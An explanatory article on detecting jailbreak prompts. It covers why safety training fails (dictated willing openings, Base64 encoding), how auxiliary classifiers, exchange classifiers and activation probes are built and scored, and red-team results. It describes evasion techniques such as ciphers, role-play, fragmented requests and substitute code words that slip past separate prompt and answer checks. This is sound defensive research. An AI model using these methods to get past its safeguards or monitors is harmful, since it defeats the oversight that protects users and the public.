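# Detecting jailbreak prompts with auxiliary classifiers and model self-checks

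## What a jailbreak detector decides and how its errors are counted

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it should refuse. A jailbreak detector is a procedure that scores a prompt, an answer or both for harm, and flags anything that scores above a set threshold. The model that the detector protects, which answers the user, is called the target model. AI companies run detectors alongside their models because safety training has reduced jailbreaks but not eliminated them.

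### How a language model reads, answers and refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The model reads the prompt's tokens, then produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it.

In most products, the model's input begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever deploys the model, followed by the user's words. According to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), these instructions apply throughout the conversation and override any message that conflicts with them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives a mild example in which the system prompt tells the model to avoid content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. A model that gives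 the system prompt priority will refuse. However, the system prompt is text in the same stream as the user's words, with no mechanism to enforce its priority, so the model follows it only as far as it has been trained to.

The order of the text also affects how much computation is needed. As the model processes text, it computes a "key" and a "value" for each token at every layer, which it uses when processing later tokens. It stores them in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) explains that this matters for long prompts because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work of processing a prompt grows with the square of its length. Each token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so the cache stays valid only while the beginning of the text stays the same. The model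 can therefore reuse nearly all of the cache when a question is added at the end of a conversation, but it must process everything again when a new system prompt is put at the start.

Models learn to refuse requests through training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that such a model is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then train it further, often by having people rank alternative answers and rewarding the model for the kind they rank higher. Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline dangerous or unethical requests.

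### Why jailbreaks work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the standard explanation in *Jailbroken*, which traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. They tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety tests. One of the milder requests asked which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request, even if the answer was inaccurate.

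They called the first weakness competing objectives. Training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, but also for following instructions and continuing a text plausibly, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. GPT-4 refused the stop-sign question when asked plainly, but answered when the prompt also dictated a cheerful, willing opening for the reply. The model followed that instruction because it looked harmless, and after such an opening a refusal would have been a very unlikely continuation. This simple attack worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, which is good evidence that its success depended largely on the willing tone.

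The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it in Base64, a common scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. Across the 32 requests, the Base64 attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. It almost never succeeded on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded text.

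All these models are now obsolete, but researchers still work with the two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when their best combination of simple attacks worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4.

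The GPT-3.5 result implies that a filter built on a weaker model may be unable to read prompts that the target model can. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. Most detectors fall short of this because a second model as large as the first would be expensive to run. One of the main disputes about detectors is how much this matters in practice.

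### A score, a threshold and a verdict

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function *g* that turns an input *x* into a number, together with a threshold *T*. The detector flags *x* if *g*(*x*) falls on the wrong side of *T*. The number can be almost anything that tends to differ between harmful and harmless cases, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability of harm or how improbable a prompt's wording is under a language model. The detector proposed in the paper uses the target model's confidence in the first token of its reply, which tends to be lower for jailbreaks.

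The threshold is a policy choice, because a stricter setting catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more innocent users. Developers often decide first how many innocent users they are willing to block, then set the threshold to match. In one comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measured how hard each system was to break.

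Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sorted 272 studies of prompt security and distinguished detection, which flags a prompt, an answer or an internal state without changing it, from mitigation, which intervenes in what the model reads or does. Defences that make the target model more inclined to refuse, such as extra safety training or a system prompt that urges caution, are mitigation. These may work well, but they don't produce a separate verdict that a company could log, adjust with a threshold or send to a reviewer.

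A jailbreak that gets past the detector can still fail, because the target model may refuse it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, therefore count an attack as successful only if the detector lets it through and the target model also produces harmful content. Suppose a detector misses 20% of jailbreaks and the target model refuses half of those. The attack success rate is then 10%, and reporting that figure as the detector's miss rate would understate the miss rate by half.

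### Where the check sits

A detector can examine the prompt, the answer, or both together. Acting on the prompt takes the least compute because the target model has not yet run, but the detector has to infer what the answer would contain from a request that may be disguised. Checking the answer avoids that guess, since a jailbreak must produce harmful output to be useful, however well it hides its purpose. However, the detector must wait for text to judge, which adds delay, and the answer may also be disguised.

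Cunningham and colleagues found both gaps in an earlier Anthropic system that used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some attackers split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through innocent material, so the prompt classifier did not detect it. Others had the model write its answer in substitute terms, for instance calling chemical reagents food flavourings. Such an answer would seem harmless to anyone who had not also read the prompt.

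Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It assesses the prompt first, then reassesses after each batch of tokens in the answer. The researchers paid people to attack both designs and counted serious breaches, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The older pair of classifiers had 13 in about 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in about 226,000, roughly half the rate. The difference could be luck, because at the older system's rate one would expect about four breaches in 226,000 queries and would see two or fewer about one time in five. A later exchange-based system had 5 in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier. That makes luck a less convincing explanation, although the test questions and bounties had changed in between.

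The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model than the Claude Opus 4 it guarded, yet after 100 hours the attackers had found only one method that worked on all eight questions. This is some evidence against a strict reading of safety-capability parity. A detector that watches for a few dangerous subjects has a narrower job than the target model, and may need less ability.

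### What happens after a flag

Some detectors stop an answer immediately, while others mark a conversation for later review. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a system that does both. Classifiers block certain weapons-related content as the model produces it, and separate monitoring checks conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that got past them. The monitoring classifiers can be stronger because no user is waiting for them and they face looser limits on computation. They run too late to block the answer, but the company can use them to learn that a jailbreak is in circulation and fix the weakness.

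An immediate block can redirect a request instead of refusing it. When a biology classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would affect many legitimate users, because it judged that a missed case could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier on a more detailed account of what is harmless, and these diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. The original error rate, though deliberate, would look very poor on a chart that treated false alarms and missed cases as equally bad.

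### Counting the errors

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it also depends on how rare harmful prompts are. When they are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the other two rates look excellent.

If a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones correctly flags 95 prompts. The remaining 999,900 prompts in the traffic are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false flags.

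| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

A reviewer would read about 106 flagged prompts for each harmful one at a 1% false-positive rate, and about six at 0.05%. If the detector blocks flagged prompts automatically, it would block one harmless request in 100 at the higher rate and one in 2,000 at the lower.

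The two lower rates in the table come from real systems. The first Anthropic system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 user conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the flag rate to 0.05% of live traffic, with the detector running silently in the background. These figures count all flags, not only mistaken ones, but nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so they serve as rough false-positive rates. Measuring rates this low takes a lot of data, since 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19, and 0.05% would be two or three.

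Precision depends on the traffic as well as the detector. If 1,000 of the million prompts were harmful instead of 100, the detector in the bottom row would reach about 66% precision. Research test sets have a much higher share of harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues matched their jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts, and at that ratio even the detector in the top row would have 99% precision.

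Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC can vary widely with the type of attack. Chen and colleagues tested an older detector that treats improbable wording as a sign of a jailbreak, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model, as the target. The detector's AUC was 0.82 on one family of machine-generated jailbreaks and 0.53 on hand-written ones that exploit competing objectives. On one set that exploits mismatched generalisation, it was 0.007, so the detector almost always rated a jailbreak as less suspicious than a harmless prompt.

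A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. One that gives 1% of harmless prompts a higher score than any jailbreak, and ranks everything else correctly, has an AUC of 0.99. But it catches no jailbreaks at any threshold that keeps its false-positive rate below 1%. Both Anthropic systems in the table have false-positive rates below 1%. For anyone deploying a detector, the detection rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate is more informative than AUC.

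All of these numbers also depend on which cases were judged harmful, and researchers usually have another model make that judgment. When Hong and colleagues had the same outputs judged again, the measured attack success changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave the judge. Small differences between papers that use different judges therefore mean little.

### Three ways to get a verdict

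The most direct way to build a detector is to train a separate classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text. It is easier to ask a language model, often the target model itself, a question such as "Is it harmful?" and treat the reply as the verdict. The third approach is to change the target model's system prompt. Chen and colleagues count all three as ways of detecting jailbreaks, while Hong and colleagues class safety instructions as mitigation. Both can be right, depending on how the instruction is worded. An instruction to be careful produces only more refusals, whereas an instruction to report suspicious requests in a recognisable form produces reports the operator can count.

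## Separate classifiers trained to recognise harmful exchanges

Auxiliary classifiers, which are separate from the model they protect, are mostly language models themselves and usually much smaller. Their developers write down what counts as harmful, gather examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, train the classifier on them, and set a threshold for flagging an exchange.

### From a written policy to a verdict

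Developers disagree about what is harmful, so building a classifier starts with choosing a policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early classifier from Meta whose policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Guidelines for each category settle difficult cases. For instance, when a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply that doesn't link to health resources breaks the policy, even if it is supportive. The Qwen team, which develops a Chinese family of open models, set out nine categories in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), including copyright violation and politically sensitive falsehoods. Classifiers built to these two policies will label many texts differently even when both work correctly.

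Training examples can come from people or from other models. Inan and colleagues took prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had one of Meta's models write a mixture of compliant and refusing answers. Meta's red team, staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and each answer separately. The researchers kept a quarter of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

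Newer classifiers rely much more on model-written text. The Qwen team assembled over 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Many of the synthetic prompts came in similarly worded pairs, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated these with models that had only been pretrained. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The resulting labels had an F1 score above 90 out of 100 when compared with a set of human labels. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is low if either is low.

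The next step is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Llama Guard started as Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. It receives the policy, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's part or the assistant's. Fine-tuning taught it to reply "safe" or "unsafe", and to follow "unsafe" with the code of the violated category. The harm score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token. The training took about one pass through the data on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Without it, Llama 2 7B produced malformed replies instead of verdicts when Inan and colleagues gave it the same task on a public test set.

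Unlike most early classifiers, Llama Guard receives the policy as part of its input. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so any change of policy means retraining. To train Llama Guard to follow whatever policy it was given, Inan and colleagues removed categories from the policy at random. When they removed the category that an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe", so the model could only classify such examples correctly by consulting the text of the policy.

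OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, accepts any policy a developer writes and reasons about how it applies before giving a verdict. This makes the model easy to adapt to a new kind of harm, but it is slow and takes a lot of compute to run. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and recommends considering one for more complex risks.

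The last step is to set the threshold using ordinary traffic. Suppose a developer is willing to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. They can score 100,000 of them and place the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores. If the classifier gives high scores to a lot of chemistry homework, the threshold has to be higher, and more jailbreaks can fall below it. Good harmless examples in the training data can therefore improve detection as well as reduce false alarms.

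### Llama Guard and its successors

Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a classifier's precision over all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. The labels in that set followed the policy Llama Guard had been trained on, which gave it an advantage. On OpenAI's own test set the two were almost level, with Llama Guard scoring 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that neither had been trained on, they scored 0.626 and 0.588. Training on the labelling policy therefore seems to account for much of Llama Guard's large lead on the first test set.

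*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors, calls Llama Guard the canonical example of a first-generation classifier and lists Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and PolyGuard among the newer ones. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

Newer and larger classifiers are not always better. The Qwen team compared several on seven sets of English prompts:

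| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1, one fixed setting | Average F1, best setting for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | – |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 87.0 | – |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor and worse than a Qwen model one-twentieth its size. The averages in the last column, which the Qwen team reported for its own models, overstate their performance. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either harmful or harmless. The team used whichever treatment scored better on each test, but an operator can't do that with live traffic because the right answers aren't known in advance. The third column uses one fixed treatment, and there even the largest Qwen3Guard scores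 slightly below PolyGuard.

The third label shows how much a score depends on the policy behind the test. Treating controversial cases as harmless raised the largest model's F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8, but lowered it on another test set, Aegis, from 91.4 to 76.0. To create the label, the Qwen team trained strict and lenient versions of the classifier by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then marked cases as controversial where the versions disagreed. The proportions alone can make a classifier stricter, which is another reason to set the threshold on real traffic.

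Llama Guard and the main version of Qwen3Guard classify complete answers. Most chatbots display an answer as the model generates it, so the user may have read the harmful part before such a classifier flags it. The Qwen team therefore made a second version that classifies the answer at every token, with a modest loss of accuracy. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had published a classifier that also worked this way.

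### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025), has a much narrower purpose than Llama Guard. It is meant to keep people without expertise from using a language model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain.

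The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what is allowed and what is not. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the published constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless part is far longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, cleaning products and school laboratory work. It also includes making fake IDs and counterfeit money, which are harmful but are listed there to teach the classifier to flag only chemical weapons.

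Sharma and colleagues turned the constitution's rules into training data almost entirely with language models. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote prompts for every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation by varying the form of an example while keeping its meaning and label. Finally, they added ordinary harmless text collected by contractors. When a new kind of attack appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new data without labelling anything by hand.

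The researchers found that adding examples generated from the harmless rules to the contractors' text improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without harmless chemistry gives innocent questions high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

Classifiers also did better when they were built from a model with pretraining alone than from the finished Claude, probably because the finished model had already learned a broader idea of harm. A model trained to be wary of any discussion of explosives, for example, has to unlearn this before it can follow a policy that covers only chemical weapons.

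### Scoring an answer while it is being written

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier receives the prompt inside a template that describes the task and ends mid-sentence, and it completes the sentence to classify the dialogue as harmful or not. It also flags any attempt to teach the target model a cipher or private code, whatever the content, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

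The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. The classifier is difficult to train because each example has only one label for the whole answer. Harmful and harmless answers often begin similarly, so the estimate has to start out uncertain and rise or fall as more text arrives.

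Let *s*(*t*) be the classifier's estimate, after token *t*, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. The simplest training rule compares *s*(*t*) with the answer's label at every token. The penalty is −log *s*(*t*) if the whole answer is harmful and −log(1 − *s*(*t*)) if it is harmless, so it is small when the estimate is close to the truth and grows steeply as the estimate becomes confidently wrong. Sharma and colleagues summed the penalties over all tokens and added a term that rewards the model for continuing to predict text well.

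In use, however, the estimates don't count equally. The system stops the first time the threshold is crossed and can't take this back, so what matters is the highest estimate so far, *m*(*t*) = max(*s*(1), …, *s*(*t*)). Training on *m*(*t*) matches how the classifier will be used, but only the token with the highest estimate then affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore used a blend of the two:

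*p*(*t*) = (1 − *ω*) · *s*(*t*) + *ω* · *m*(*t*)

The weight *ω* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The classifier first learns from every token, then gradually learns to avoid any single high estimate that would cut off a harmless answer.

The researchers found that classifying text by completing a sentence, as the input classifier does, was more accurate than producing a number at every token. They still chose the per-token method for classifying answers because it made streaming simpler.

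They also tested whether the system stopped answers soon enough, using 10,000 answers to jailbreaks. It blocked about 97%. In 117 cases the output classifier reacted only after the user had been shown harmful text. Counting only whether an answer was eventually blocked would have missed these failures, though they were just over 1% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms for the two classifiers combined. They tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit let the system refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations in WildChat than the target model refused on its own. Another allowed an increase of at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse too much.

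### How well the pair held up

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No submission succeeded on all ten questions.

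The prototype classifiers withstood determined attackers, but they also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which meant far more false alarms than any commercial service could accept.

The researchers then took a random sample of the attackers' prompts and ran them against versions of the system with different parts removed. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no training to refuse and 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for a model that refuses almost nothing, probably because attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what they wanted.

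A second, more practical system used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, some using techniques absent from the training data, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This system also produced the 0.38-point rise in refusals on ordinary traffic, which was not statistically significant.

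False alarms were concentrated among chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder and more specialised. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough at advanced chemistry to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. This supports the idea that a detector needs some of the ability of the model it guards, even when it covers only one subject.

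In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with it over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. An automated grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. However, participants had only a week, while attackers could target a commercial product for much longer.

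### Why separate checks leave a gap

Replacing sensitive words with innocent ones works because the prompt contains the key to the code and the answer contains the information, so neither looks dangerous on its own. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that must not reveal the culprit in an unpublished detective novel. A user proposes a game in which each character stands for a type of weather, with rain for the butler and sunshine for the gardener, and asks for the forecast for the final chapter. The chatbot replies that rain will arrive by evening, which tells the user that the butler is the culprit.

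A classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish a leak worded as an ordinary weather forecast from the same forecast given to someone planning a picnic. It must give identical text an identical score, so it will either miss the leak or block the harmless forecast. More training can't fix this, because the information needed to tell the two apart is in the prompt.

A classifier that reads only the prompt can recognise the game, but it has to decide before the chatbot has revealed the culprit, declined, or made something up. Blocking every prompt that sets up a code would stop this attack, but it would also block many harmless word games.

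In the detective example, an exchange classifier receives both the rule that rain means the butler and the reply that rain is coming, which is enough to identify the leak. Cunningham and colleagues expected the exchange classifier they introduced in January 2026 to help with fragmented requests too. They had noticed that the target model often reassembles the fragments at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

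Llama Guard assessed answers in the context of the whole conversation before Anthropic did. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier marks the question as safe and the answer as criminal planning. Anthropic's contribution was to assess the exchange continuously as the answer appears, and to measure the effect with people paid to break the system.

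### The exchange classifier against the older pair

The table below gives the design and results of Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. High-risk vulnerabilities are strategies that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, judged by the same half-the-detail standard as in 2025. Both systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the comparison doesn't favour either one for refusing more often.

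| | Older pair | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Model that reads the answer | a smaller model, without the prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5, with the prompt |
| Target model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
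| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals of live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. This is correct as a rate per query, but it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the second test. The rate of the most serious failures, strategies that worked on all eight questions, hardly differed, at about 0.6 per 100,000 queries against the older pair and 0.4 against the exchange classifier. Attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find such a strategy against the older pair and 100 hours against the exchange classifier, but the second figure comes from a single attack.

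It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the prompt. The exchange classifier is the older system's input classifier, applied to answers as well without additional training. A larger model than before therefore checks the answers, which accounts for the extra compute. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the gain could have come from size alone. Cunningham and colleagues did not report a test of Haiku 3.5 reading answers without their prompts, which would have separated the two effects.

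The difference in target models probably matters less. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers, and the 2025 tests support this, since safety training reduced the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%.

The exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the older pair, even though both systems had been set to the same refusal rate on WildChat. Its better resistance to attack therefore didn't come from blocking more users. However, the live rates come from each system's first week in use, and the traffic may have differed between those weeks.

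Outside researchers have not been able to make the same comparison. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's classifiers out of their tests because the company runs them only around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. The evidence for the exchange classifier therefore comes from Anthropic and the attackers it paid. Anthropic next reduced the additional compute by running a first check that uses less compute on all traffic, and later by reading the target model's internal activations.

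## Classifiers that read the target model's activations

A probe is a very small classifier that takes the target model's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token, and they carry much of the information that the model uses to choose its next words. Because a probe reuses these numbers, it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again, as a separate classifier does. Developers train a probe on labelled examples, as they would an auxiliary classifier, and leave the target model unchanged. But a probe also resembles a self-check, because it depends on the target model's own processing of the text.

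Probes therefore offer a low-compute way around safety-capability parity, the idea that a detector must be about as capable as the model it protects. If the target model can decode a Base64 prompt, its activations may reflect the decoded meaning, and a tiny probe could detect it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, cites earlier evidence that probes defend against ciphers better than language-model classifiers do.

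### From activations to a score

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its score after token *t* is

*s*(*t*) = σ(*w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is a list of weights, one per activation, and *w* · *a*(*t*) is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* moves all the scores up or down. The value in brackets, called the logit, can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into a probability. A logit of −3 becomes about 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95.

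Training only has to find *w* and *b*. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, probing every layer takes about 188,000 weights, while even a small language model has billions of parameters. The activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it, including those in the prompt, so a probe scores an answer in context, as an exchange classifier does.

### Learning from labels on whole exchanges

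Like Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, a probe scores every token but usually learns from one label per exchange. Suppose the chatbot in the detective-novel example gives two answers that open with the same hundred tokens about a country house. One then names the murderer and is labelled "harmful", while the other describes the garden and is labelled "harmless". The shared opening therefore appears once with each label. If every token counts equally in training, the probe minimises its penalty on the opening by giving it a score of 0.5, which is far too high for a harmless description of a house.

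Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first was to average the logit over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not cause a flag. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 16, the average is about −0.9, which is still on the harmless side. In live use they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

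They also changed how much each token counts. The penalty for an exchange became

*L* = Σ *q*(*t*) · *ℓ*(*t*), with *q*(*t*) = e^(*z*(*t*)/τ) / Σ e^(*z*(*u*)/τ)

Here *z*(*t*) is the averaged logit, and *ℓ*(*t*) is the logarithmic penalty at token *t*, the same one used to train the output classifier. The weights *q*(*t*) add up to 1 because the denominator sums over every token *u* in the exchange. Tokens with higher logits get more weight, and the temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much more.

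Suppose the probe gives the 100 opening tokens a logit of −4 and the 20 tokens that name the murderer a logit of 4. The opening then carries less than 0.2% of the weight in the harmful answer, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. If the probe wrongly gave a logit of 4 to 20 tokens about the garden, those tokens would carry over 99% of the weight in the harmless answer, and the penalty would be large. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag stops the answer.

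A very high τ weights all tokens equally, and a τ near 0 counts only the highest-scoring token. The blend used for the output classifier has the same two extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and that using both lowered it most.

### The probe against separate classifiers

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers' exchanges had been used as training data. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers compared it with two exchange classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. They set the thresholds so that all three refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

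The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. The attack success rate was lowest, at about 1.4%, when the probe read every layer, and consistently higher when it read fewer. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Few WildChat conversations are about advanced science, so matching the detectors on WildChat does not reveal these extra false positives.

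The test also used recorded attacks, which nobody had revised to get past the probe. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic's 2025 forerunner to this work, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Their probes, which judged only prompts, were weaker. The best did better than a separate classifier that needed roughly 2% of the target model's compute, but worse than one that needed roughly 9%. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which needed 0.6%. A copy of the target model with its last layer retrained did much better, performing about as well as a classifier that needed 25%.

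### Why different mistakes are useful

A probe can improve a system even if it is less accurate than the existing classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of jailbreaks. Adding a second classifier that misses the same 10% would not catch any more of them, but adding a probe that misses 20% would leave only 2% undetected if its misses are independent of the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of detectors by averaging their logits. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone, and fewer than combining the two separate classifiers. They chose the averaging weights on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the pair that included the probe.

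The researchers then compared how the detectors' scores ranked the exchanges. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the small classifier's ranking did. All three detectors had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The lower agreement may not explain the whole gain, because the probe was also more accurate than the small classifier it replaced in the pair.

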